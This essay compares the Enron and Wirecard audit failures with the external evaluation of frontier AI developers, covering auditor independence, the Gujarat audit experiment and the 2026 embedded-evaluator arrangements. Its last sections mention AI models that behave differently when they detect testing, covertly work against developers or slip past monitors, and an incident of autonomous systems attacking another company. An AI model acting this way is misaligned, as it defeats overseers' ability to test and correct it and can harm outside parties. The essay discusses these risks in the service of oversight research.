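# Do the Enron and Wirecard failures hold lessons for outside oversight of AI companies?

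## What did Enron and Wirecard hide, and who was meant to notice?

Enron, an American energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Wirecard, a German payments company, went bankrupt in June 2020. Each had published false accounts for years with an outside auditor's approval, and neither country's public supervisor stepped in in time. Both are now standard cases in the study of corporate oversight. Since at least 2023, researchers have also cited them in proposals for checking frontier AI developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI systems are among the most capable.

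An AI developer knows far more about its own systems than outsiders do, much as a company's managers know more about its finances than its shareholders do. The public has to take the developer's published statements on trust unless someone independent can check them. Whether the analogy is useful depends on what Enron and Wirecard hid, and on how the people whose job was to notice missed it.

### Enron's debts

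A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes. Lenders use it to judge whether the company can repay them, so a company that borrows heavily has a motive to leave some of its debt out. Enron did this through off-balance-sheet entities, which are legally separate companies or partnerships that hold assets and borrow money in their own names. Such entities are not improper in themselves. Under American accounting rules in the 1990s, a company could leave an entity's debts out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in money worth at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets. The reasoning was that someone else then bore the risk.

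In several of Enron's entities, nobody outside the company bore the risk. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, ran some of the partnerships himself while also acting for Enron. In an entity called Chewco, part of the supposedly outside money was in effect Enron's own. Other entities promised to cover Enron's losses on its investments, which let Enron report no loss when an investment fell in value. But these entities had little to pay with except Enron shares, so if the investment and the shares fell together, they couldn't cover the loss.

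In the autumn of 2001, Enron disclosed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American securities markets, was investigating it. Fastow left, and the company restated its accounts for the previous four and a half years, formally admitting that the published versions were wrong. The restatement put hidden debts back on the balance sheet and removed nearly $600 million of the profit Enron had reported since 1997. On 2 December Enron filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Thousands of employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings, and shareholders lost billions of dollars, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report on the people and institutions that should have caught the fraud.

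### Wirecard's cash

Wirecard's fraud was cruder than Enron's. The company processed card payments for online merchants. It said that in places where it had no licence, partner firms did the processing and passed on a share of the fees. By 2019 Wirecard attributed about half of its revenue and nearly all of its profit to three such partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Prosecutors in Munich say that this business did not exist.

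A company that invents revenue also has to explain where the money is. Wirecard said outside trustees held it in Asian bank accounts. The supposed balance grew to 1.9 billion euros, about a quarter of the assets Wirecard claimed. Letters appeared to confirm the balance. R. Shanmugaratnam, who ran a corporate services firm in Singapore, stated in writing that his firm held 1.1 billion euros for Wirecard. In January 2026, a Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in prison for falsifying accounts.

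The *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and in October 2019 the company hired KPMG, a competitor of its regular auditor EY, for a special investigation. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify that 1 billion euros in foreign accounts existed. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY had not found sufficient evidence for 1.9 billion euros in cash. The two Philippine banks that were supposed to hold the money said Wirecard was not a client. On 22 June the company conceded that the cash probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

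### The watchdogs

Enron and Wirecard each had several groups with a duty to watch them. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs named seven kinds of watchdog around Enron. Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues (2020) counted five lines of defence for Wirecard in *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*, a study for the European Parliament. They grouped the bodies that oversee financial reporting and auditing into one of these lines.

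| Company | Watchdog | What it had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | Board of directors | Whether managers served the shareholders, above all in deals with insiders |
| Enron | Arthur Andersen, the auditor | Whether the accounts followed the rules and gave a fair picture |
| Enron | Investment banks | Whether the securities they structured and sold were sound |
| Enron | Lawyers | Whether transactions were lawful and had the legal effect that Enron wanted |
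| Enron | Wall Street analysts | Whether the shares were worth their price |
| Enron | Credit rating agencies | Whether Enron could repay its debts |
| Enron | SEC | Whether public filings told investors what the law required |
| Wirecard | Internal control system | Whether recorded payments and contracts were genuine |
| Wirecard | Supervisory board | Whether the management board ran the company properly |
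| Wirecard | EY, the auditor | Whether the accounts followed the rules and gave a fair picture |
| Wirecard | Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) | Whether listed companies' published accounts followed the rules |
| Wirecard | Auditor Oversight Body | Whether auditors did their work properly |
| Wirecard | BaFin, the financial supervisor | Whether the securities market was transparent and fair to investors |

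Every watchdog in the table performed badly. All 15 analysts who covered Enron for major Wall Street firms were telling investors to buy when the first news of its misdeeds came out. Ten still were three weeks later, after Enron announced its restatement. The rating agencies classed Enron's debt as a safe investment until four days before the bankruptcy. SEC staff had not reviewed any of Enron's annual filings after 1997. In Wirecard's case, Langenbucher and colleagues concluded that all five lines of defence had failed in some way. These included BaFin, the German financial regulator, which at one point filed a criminal complaint against the journalist behind the *Financial Times* reports.

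A table like this can make the protection look stronger than it was, because the public supervisors in both countries relied on private bodies. The SEC had a small staff and treated boards and auditors as the first restraint on fraud. When BaFin wanted Wirecard's accounts examined in early 2019, it had to begin by asking FREP, a private panel with a public mandate. So when a supervisor raised no concerns, it often had not checked the company independently.

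### Finding a problem and saying so

Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs concluded that almost none of the watchdogs had noticed what was wrong at Enron, and that any who had noticed neither put it right nor warned investors. These are different failures, and the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo had separated them twenty years earlier. Her 1981 definition of audit quality, which Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote in full, is the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. It remains one of the two most cited definitions in the field, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*. As a formula:

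audit quality = P(discovery) × P(reporting, given discovery)

The second factor is a conditional probability. It covers only the breaches that the auditor has already found.

Suppose two auditors each face 100 breaches. The first is skilled but timid, with a 0.9 chance of discovering a breach and a 0.2 chance of reporting what it discovers. It finds 90 breaches, reports 18 and keeps quiet about 72. The second is brave but unskilled, with the two chances reversed. It finds 20 breaches, reports 18, keeps quiet about 2 and misses the other 80. Both have a 0.18 chance of discovering and reporting any given breach. An investor who sees only the published reports cannot tell them apart, because each auditor leaves 82 breaches unreported.

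The two auditors need very different remedies. Training that raises the chance of discovery by 0.1 lifts the skilled, timid auditor's score by only 0.02, from 0.18 to 0.20, but lifts the other auditor's by 0.09, to 0.27. Making honesty safer or silence riskier would help the timid auditor more. If its chance of reporting rose from 0.2 to 0.9, its score would rise to 0.81. *External Audit Quality*, a literature review, ties discovery to the auditor's competence and reporting to its independence from the client. That is roughly right, though a lack of independence can also damage discovery, because an auditor who would prefer not to know something may avoid looking for it.

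Simunic and Stein made a related complaint about DeAngelo's own theory that large audit firms should be better because they have more clients to lose if someone catches them cheating. They found the link between that threat and the chance of discovering a breach "very vague", and they had a point. Fear of losing clients gives auditors a reason to be honest about what they find, but it is much less clear that it makes them better at finding breaches.

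In practice both factors fail. Rajgopal and colleagues classified the allegations against auditors in 153 class action lawsuits that courts had not dismissed and in SEC enforcement actions concerning 141 companies. Auditors were accused of failing to gather enough sound evidence, which is mostly a matter of discovery, in 200 cases. They were accused of lacking independence from the client in 122 and of failing to express an appropriate opinion in 156. Many cases involved several allegations. Nearly all ended in settlement, so the counts show what lawyers and the SEC thought they could argue, and the sample includes only suspect audits. Still, the counts suggest that fixing one factor would not be enough.

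### Who looks at AI developers from outside

The AI industry's outside bodies are much newer. Some are private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, most of which concentrate on particular risks. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government institutes that test models, sometimes before release. Others are regulators with legal powers over developers. The clearest example is the European Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. A supervisor is a public body that oversees companies or auditors, as BaFin does. The government institutes partly fit both definitions.

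These bodies mostly do evaluation, which is different from auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, activities, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. An evaluator may report that a model completes a certain share of hacking tasks, while an auditor would have to say whether the developer's description of its safeguards is true, or whether it kept to its own safety policy.

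Financial auditors offer reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no error or falsehood large enough to matter to investors. The public tends to take this as a guarantee. A conference volume from the American accountants' professional body, AICPA (1993), called this difference the expectation gap. It described nine new auditing standards that came out in 1988, thirteen years before Enron collapsed, and were supposed to narrow the gap, in part by giving auditors more responsibility for detecting irregularities.

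As of January 2026, AI had no counterpart to Arthur Andersen's yearly opinion on Enron. Outside assessments dealt mainly with what models can do, and Brundage and colleagues knew of none that explicitly covered a developer's safety culture. Outsiders rarely verified developers' claims, partly because few were specific enough to verify. Brundage and colleagues suggest treating the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, as the equivalent of a financial statement, and the developer's safety and security measures as the equivalent of internal controls. The comparison is reasonable, but accountants have detailed rules for what a correct financial statement looks like, and nobody has yet written such rules for system cards.

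### What writers on AI have taken from the frauds

Three publications draw lessons from the frauds directly for AI developers. All three call for checkers to be more independent of the companies they check, but their lessons are otherwise rather different.

The earliest paper, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), presents Enron as a notorious failure of external scrutiny. Following a 2003 article by Paul Healy and Krishna Palepu, it gives four causes: the auditors lacked independence from management, they had incentives not to criticise it, they worked to formulaic standards, and the committee that oversaw them lacked expertise and resources. The paper then sets out six requirements for scrutiny of AI, abbreviated as ASPIRE: Access, Searching attitude, Proportionality to the risks, Independence, Resources and Expertise. Four of the six correspond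 almost one for one to the Enron causes. For instance, a searching attitude addresses the problem of formulaic standards because it requires evaluators to try creatively to break a model as well as run standard tests.

Access and proportionality have no counterpart in the paper's account of Enron. This makes sense for access, because a company's auditor can normally count on seeing the books, while an AI evaluator's access still depends largely on the developer's consent. The paper gives Enron only two sentences, which illustrate the framework but do little to support it. It uses other scandals to illustrate other dangers: Volkswagen for cars designed to meet emissions standards only during tests, Boeing for rushed certification, and the tobacco companies for hiding what they knew about harm.

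In *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, Winecoff (2024), a fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology, draws mainly a lesson about company culture. Enron's 1998 annual report professed respect, integrity, communication and excellence, but the company ignored or retaliated against employees who questioned its accounting. Winecoff advises AI companies to turn their published principles into working practices, protect internal critics, reward staff for work on risk and avoid hiring only people who think alike. Winecoff also warns against "audit washing", in which a company hires an outside auditor that will not look hard, and notes that AI auditing had no field-wide professional standards to prevent this. The advice is sensible, but it is addressed to the companies themselves, and a company whose managers would be exposed by a more open culture, as Enron's would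 have been, is the least likely to follow it.

Of the three papers, the one by Brundage and colleagues covers financial auditing in the most depth and is the only one to use Wirecard. An appendix compares six fields in which outsiders check safety or honesty, including aviation and food safety, and treats financial auditing as both a model and a warning. Auditing is a model because it shows that independent professionals can examine very sensitive information and publish conclusions that strangers rely on. As a warning, the authors cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of how the wish to keep a large client can distort an auditor's judgement, although the appendix gives fee figures only for Enron. Some of the authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the field's growth.

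Audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, so Brundage and colleagues argue that an AI auditing regime must either state openly that it does not cover some kinds of deception, or combine unusually deep access and laborious testing with severe penalties for misrepresentation. They propose four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If they are right, auditors could not yet promise to catch an AI developer that lied the way Wirecard did.

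### Facts that somebody knew

One reason to doubt all of these comparisons is that the frauds were lies about facts that executives knew. The courts settled this in Enron's case when Fastow pleaded guilty in 2004 and when, in 2006, a jury convicted Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive, of fraud and conspiracy.

A court in Munich is still deciding who at Wirecard knew that its accounts were false. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says that the partner business was real and that people around Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who fled in 2020, diverted its profits without his knowledge. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that the presiding judge called Braun's theory speculation in September 2026 and said that the court had found no sign that the business existed. The verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). The outcome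 matters little for the comparison with AI, because even on Braun's version, somebody senior at Wirecard knew that the published accounts were false. Oliver Bellenhaus, a co-defendant and the prosecution's chief witness, has confirmed the main charges.

With a frontier model, there may be no insider who knows the full truth. Anderljung and colleagues worry that developers will misrepresent what they know, but they also say that even developers who tried in earnest would be unlikely to find every important flaw. They suggest that outside scrutinisers may resemble scientists more than auditors. DeAngelo's formula assumes that a breach already exists for the auditor to discover. An auditor could have asked two banks in the Philippines whether they held Wirecard's money and received a yes or no. An evaluator has nobody to ask for a complete account of what a new model can do, because the developer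 may be just as unsure.

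## Does an auditor who depends on its client go easy on it?

Enron chose and paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and Wirecard did the same with EY. This auditee-pays model is the normal way to buy an audit, although an audit is supposed to protect investors and lenders outside the company. A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion can hire a different auditor, so auditors seem to have a reason to be lenient. The research on whether this makes them lenient is mixed, and Enron's case fits the theory much better than Wirecard's.

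### How dependence works

The simplest pressure on an auditor is the fee. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so a critical opinion this year can cost an auditor next year's income. Some audit firms add to the pressure by selling the first audit at a discount, a practice called low-balling. Suppose an audit costs $1 million to carry out, and the firm charges $0.8 million in the first year and $1.2 million in each later year. The firm breaks even only at the end of the second year, so it loses money if the client leaves before then.

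An auditor has more to lose when it also sells consulting to its client. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66 per cent of their revenue and 70 per cent of their profit from services other than auditing. Such an auditor may have to judge the results of its own advice, and to criticise a company whose managers are deciding whether to buy more.

A firm with thousands of clients can survive losing one, but the loss may damage the career of the partner responsible. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by the campaigning group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes Robert Conway, a former audit partner, who wrote that a partner's job security comes mainly from a "book of business", meaning a list of clients. Richard Kaplan, a law professor and former junior auditor, recalled that colleagues admired people who kept clients happy more than they admired experts in accounting standards.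 POGO wants to change the system and chose witnesses who support its case, but the accounting firm Grant Thornton told regulators much the same in 2011, writing that no partner wants to be the one who loses an important client. Auditors also often go on to work for companies they have audited, which gives them another reason to stay on good terms.

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most biased audits come from people who think they are being fair. In one experiment they describe, students were given the same information and estimated the value of a fictional company for sale, some as the seller's auditor and others as the buyer's. Although the researchers rewarded accuracy, the seller's auditors gave estimates about 30 per cent higher on average. In another, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases,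 and were about 30 per cent more likely to approve the accounts if they had been told to imagine that the company had hired them. The clients were imaginary and no real fees were at stake, so the experiments don't show how large the bias is in practice, but they do suggest that even an imaginary client can bias an auditor's judgement. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting professor, the article also cites evidence that people cannot get rid of such biases by trying.

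Moore and colleagues suggest how a small bias might grow into something like Enron. In the first year, the auditor accepts a borderline practice. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond what the rules allow, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. By the third year, the auditor is approving a clear breach in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth, both are hiding what they did before. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Its application to Andersen is a hypothesis, since Moore and colleagues have no year-by-year record of what the firm's auditors were thinking.

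The difference between bias and corruption matters for policy because longer prison sentences will deter an auditor who is weighing a bribe, but not one who sincerely believes the accounts are fair and so has no reason to think about prison. However, a theory of unconscious bias is hard to refute, because nearly any lenient audit is consistent with it, even if there is no incriminating memo.

### Half of one per cent

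In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million. A U.S. Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron's board found that about $25 million of this was for auditing and about $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did internal auditing, which a company's own staff normally does, and helped design some of the structures that its auditors then had to judge. It billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, which Fastow ran. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit", and most of its directors thought it was an advantage.

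Enron's directors did little to check whether Andersen was still independent. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, rarely had contact with Andersen outside official meetings. At a hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, and that auditors who did so "would not last very long."

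Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, had a reply to people who thought the fees explained everything. In January 2002 he said on television that Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and that Enron brought in a fraction of 1 per cent of its fees. He was right about the arithmetic:

$52 million ÷ $10,000 million = 0.52 per cent

Rules that measure an auditor's dependence on a client by its share of the whole firm's fees can miss cases like Enron. European Union rules require auditors to discuss safeguards when one listed client has supplied more than 15 per cent of the firm's fees for three years running, and Britain's ethical standard for auditors uses a limit of 10 per cent. To reach even the lower figure, Enron would have had to pay Andersen $1 billion a year, about 19 times what it actually paid. Andersen expected its income from Enron to grow to $100 million a year, which would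 still have been only 1 per cent of the firm's fees.

A client can account for a much larger share of revenue for one office or partner than for the whole firm. In an office with revenue of, say, $200 million a year, a client paying $52 million would account for 26 per cent. For the partner in charge of the account, it might be nearly all the revenue they bring in. At Enron that partner was David Duncan in Houston, whose career, according to the business law professor Robert Prentice, "essentially hung on the success of Enron". A cap on the firm's income from one client doesn't address this, because it measures the income of the whole firm rather than that of the people who decide what to say to the client.

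Andersen's leaders shared the blame with its Houston office. Moore and colleagues report that Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which was responsible for holding its auditors to the rules, objected to some of Enron's accounting, but people at the highest levels of the firm overruled it. In February 2001, Andersen accountants met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to a summary email quoted by Fox News (2015), they talked about Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he earned from the partnership. They estimated that fees could reach $100 million a year, judged the risks manageable, and kept the client.

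Andersen badly misjudged the risks. Its staff destroyed Enron documents in the autumn of 2001, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. On DeAngelo's theory, the $10 billion a year that Andersen stood to lose should have made it strict, but it took the risk for a client worth half of one per cent of that.

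### What Andersen already knew

Andersen had found many of the problems itself. When it audited Enron's accounts for 1997, it proposed corrections of $51 million, which would have cut the year's profit from $105 million to $54 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from his role overseeing the audit. Enron's directors later told the subcommittee that Andersen had never passed its concerns on to them, although they had given its auditors regular chances to speak without Enron's managers in the room.

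Andersen gave a different account. Its head of auditing, C. E. Andrews, told Congress in December 2001 that the firm had made "honest errors", including a mistaken professional judgement about one partnership, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001). In February 2002 a committee of Enron's own board concluded that Andersen had not met its professional responsibilities. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) reported Andrews's reply that the committee was trying to shift blame from Enron's leaders. He had a point, since the board had approved many of the transactions. But the subcommittee had no motive to protect those leaders, and it also found that Andersen had gone along with accounting that worried its own staff.

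So Andersen was mostly weak at reporting problems rather than finding them. Chewco may be an exception, because Berardino told Congress that Enron had withheld important facts about it.

### EY and the bank balances

Wirecard's auditors had the more basic task of finding out whether the money was in the bank. Auditors usually write to the bank and have it reply to them directly, so that the client can't alter the answer. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had not done this for three years with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held a large part of Wirecard's cash, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. EY said in its defence that many people in several countries had worked together to deceive it. That is true, as Shanmugaratnam's conviction for falsifying the trustee's letters confirms, but asking the bank directly would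 have been a good way to catch forged letters.

In 2023 Germany's Auditor Oversight Body ruled that EY had breached its professional duties when it audited Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm 500,000 euros and banned it for two years from accepting new audits of listed companies and other companies of public interest. It also fined five auditors between 23,000 and 300,000 euros each. The ban probably hurt EY more than the firm's fine, which was tiny for its size.

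Thousands of shareholders want EY to pay for their losses, and six years after the collapse they are still arguing about which procedure to use. German law allows a model case, in which one court settles questions common to many lawsuits. In February 2025 a Bavarian court refused to let the claims against EY into the Wirecard model case. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, upheld that ruling in October 2026, as Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reported. According to Schebitz's *Wirecard* (2026), claims against a company's auditor do not fall under the old version of the model-case law. The judges did not decide whether EY owes anybody money. The investors' lawyers even welcomed the decision because they can now try to resume paused individual lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). Moore and colleagues doubt that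 lawsuits keep auditors honest, partly because the threat is so remote compared with tomorrow's meeting with the client.

EY appears to have failed to discover the fraud at Wirecard, rather than to report it. It did not confirm the balances and so did not learn that they were false. When it finally saw in June 2020 that the evidence was missing, it refused to approve the accounts, as an auditor should. However, the *Financial Times* also reported that an EY employee had warned the firm in 2016 that senior Wirecard managers might have committed fraud, which gave EY a strong reason to write to the banks. EY's auditors may just have been careless, or they may have come to prefer not to ask after years of approving the accounts.

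Fees alone don't seem to explain why EY missed the problems at Wirecard. Wirecard also hired and paid KPMG, which still reported within about six months that it could not verify the cash. But KPMG had a narrow assignment to look into public allegations and no earlier opinions of its own to defend, while EY had been approving Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. This difference fits escalation of commitment better than it fits financial dependence alone, though one case can't settle it, and by late 2019 any accountant would have known that Wirecard was under close public scrutiny.

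### Do better-paid auditors give softer opinions?

Enron and Wirecard became famous because their audits failed, so we can't use them to judge how often dependent auditors do a good job. Researchers study that by comparing large numbers of companies, and those comparisons give weaker evidence that auditors go easy on clients they depend on.

Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial distress. An auditor that doubts such a company can survive the next year is supposed to say so in a going-concern opinion. Managers hate these opinions because they frighten lenders and customers, so an auditor that had compromised its independence should issue fewer of them. DeFond and his colleagues found no significant link between these opinions and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. They concluded that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation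 outweighs what an auditor could gain by going easy on a client.

Other research is divided. Moore and colleagues, who believe that auditors are biased, cite three studies in which high consulting fees seem to have affected auditors' judgement and six that dispute this. Counting studies is a crude way to weigh the evidence, but a large and general effect would probably have been easier to find.

There are some reasons not to conclude from this that auditors are unbiased. A company close to bankruptcy has few future fees to offer, and if it fails, the auditor can expect lawsuits almost at once. Enron in 1999, by contrast, looked healthy and was spending more every year. Studying distressed companies therefore means looking for leniency where the auditor has least to gain from it. Complicated companies also buy more consulting and are harder to audit, so it is difficult to separate the effect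 of the fees from the effect of the harder audit. Finally, all the auditors in these studies were hired by the companies they audited, so comparing those who earn a lot from a client with those who earn less cannot detect a bias that they all share.

*Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), by Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey, has the same difficulty. It examines how often about 1,000 large American companies had to restate their accounts between 1997 and 2001. After controlling for client size, region, industry and year, it found no evidence that Andersen's clients restated more often than those of the other big firms. This is good evidence against the popular idea that Andersen was unusually bad, but the other firms' audits may have been poor too. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) note that restatements by American companies averaged 28 a year from 1977 to 1997 and 160 a year from 1998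 to 2002. Restatements also count only errors that were eventually caught, and an average across Andersen's clients could hide a problem in one office.

If Eisenberg and Macey are right, destroying Andersen removed one of five large firms with much the same incentives. Testing whether those incentives matter would require changing them for some auditors and not others.

### The Gujarat experiment

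*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this question using environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and could withdraw the certificate for false reports, and no audit firm was allowed to work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But a factory could still buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors hadn't taken them.

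The two-year experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which stayed in the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work. Independent engineers then repeated a random fifth of each auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for readings close to the engineers'. At the end of that year, they sent the same engineers to a sample of factories in the ordinary system to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

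| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The auditors in the ordinary system reported a remarkable number of factories as just under the limit, meaning between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The engineers found that 59 per cent of the factories in this system were over the limit for dust, while the auditors had reported only 7 per cent.

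Across all the pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The reforms cut this share by about 80 per cent. If we assume that auditors never invented a breach, we can also apply DeAngelo's formula. In the ordinary system, about 44 per cent of the engineers' readings were over the limit, compared with only about 16 per cent of the auditors', so the auditors were discovering and reporting roughly 35 per cent of the real breaches. In the reformed system, the figures were about 39 per cent for the engineers and 33 per cent for the auditors, so the auditors were discovering and reporting roughly 86 per cent.

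Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the reformed rules. So the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. The result also counts against the more pessimistic versions of the bias theory. Bazerman and two colleagues had called an earlier article on the subject *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, and Duflo and colleagues treated their experiment partly as a test of whether better incentives could overcome the bias. They largely could, although 39 per cent of dust readings were just under the limit, which is still suspiciously many.

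The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones released less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so most of them kept polluting as before.

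The experiment does not show that changing who pays would be enough. The reforms were introduced as a package because there were too few factories to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts would work alone. With central payment but no random assignment, for example, factories could still shop for a friendly auditor, and a higher fee without any checks might not improve the audits. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the reformed system got the new terms at once, so there was no comparison group for the bonus.

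Auditing a Gujarati textile factory also differs from auditing Enron. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up their numbers, while Andersen's staff argued about real transactions under complicated rules. A financial auditor needs a long time to learn a large company's books, and Duflo and colleagues accept that in such cases an assignment should last longer than a year. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. Gujarat is the best evidence that this kind of reform can work, but engineers there could check an auditor's reading by measuring dust from the same chimney ten days later.

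## Are AI evaluators dependent on the companies they test?

AI evaluators do depend on the companies they test, but currently more for access than for money. METR, a non-profit evaluator, takes no payment for its assessments, so it can't lose a fee as Andersen could have lost Enron's. It can still lose access, because evaluators rely on a developer's goodwill to test its present and future models. This dependence became easier to study in the autumn of 2026, when developers began to let evaluators work inside the company and some evaluators published the terms.

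### The September pledges

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Developers use their own models internally long before releasing them, so a model can do harm before any outsider sees it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone. And a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the point at which evaluators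 usually get access. Apollo was preparing to do embedded work itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument seems right.

An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator with continuing access inside the developer, which can be nearly as broad as an employee's. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft spoke in favour of the idea, as did Elon Musk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much looser than Altman's, because a company can partner with an evaluator while showing it very little.

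Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the large consulting company Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions, as in a financial audit.

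Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve when evaluators need the company's permission to access its systems. A week after Anthropic's statement, law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. One reason to doubt that it would is that Anthropic picked its own evaluators, as Enron picked its auditor, Andersen. Factories in the reformed part of the Gujarat experiment could not choose their auditors.

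### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table draws on the assessors' statements and on the parts of OpenAI's announcement quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

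| Assessor | Question | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for redactions |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
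| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models, selected internal tests and a large number of past transcripts | A report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training? | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | Findings as the work goes on, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

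Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding good results. METR may set its own priorities within the run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. It has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of how well OpenAI's monitors work.

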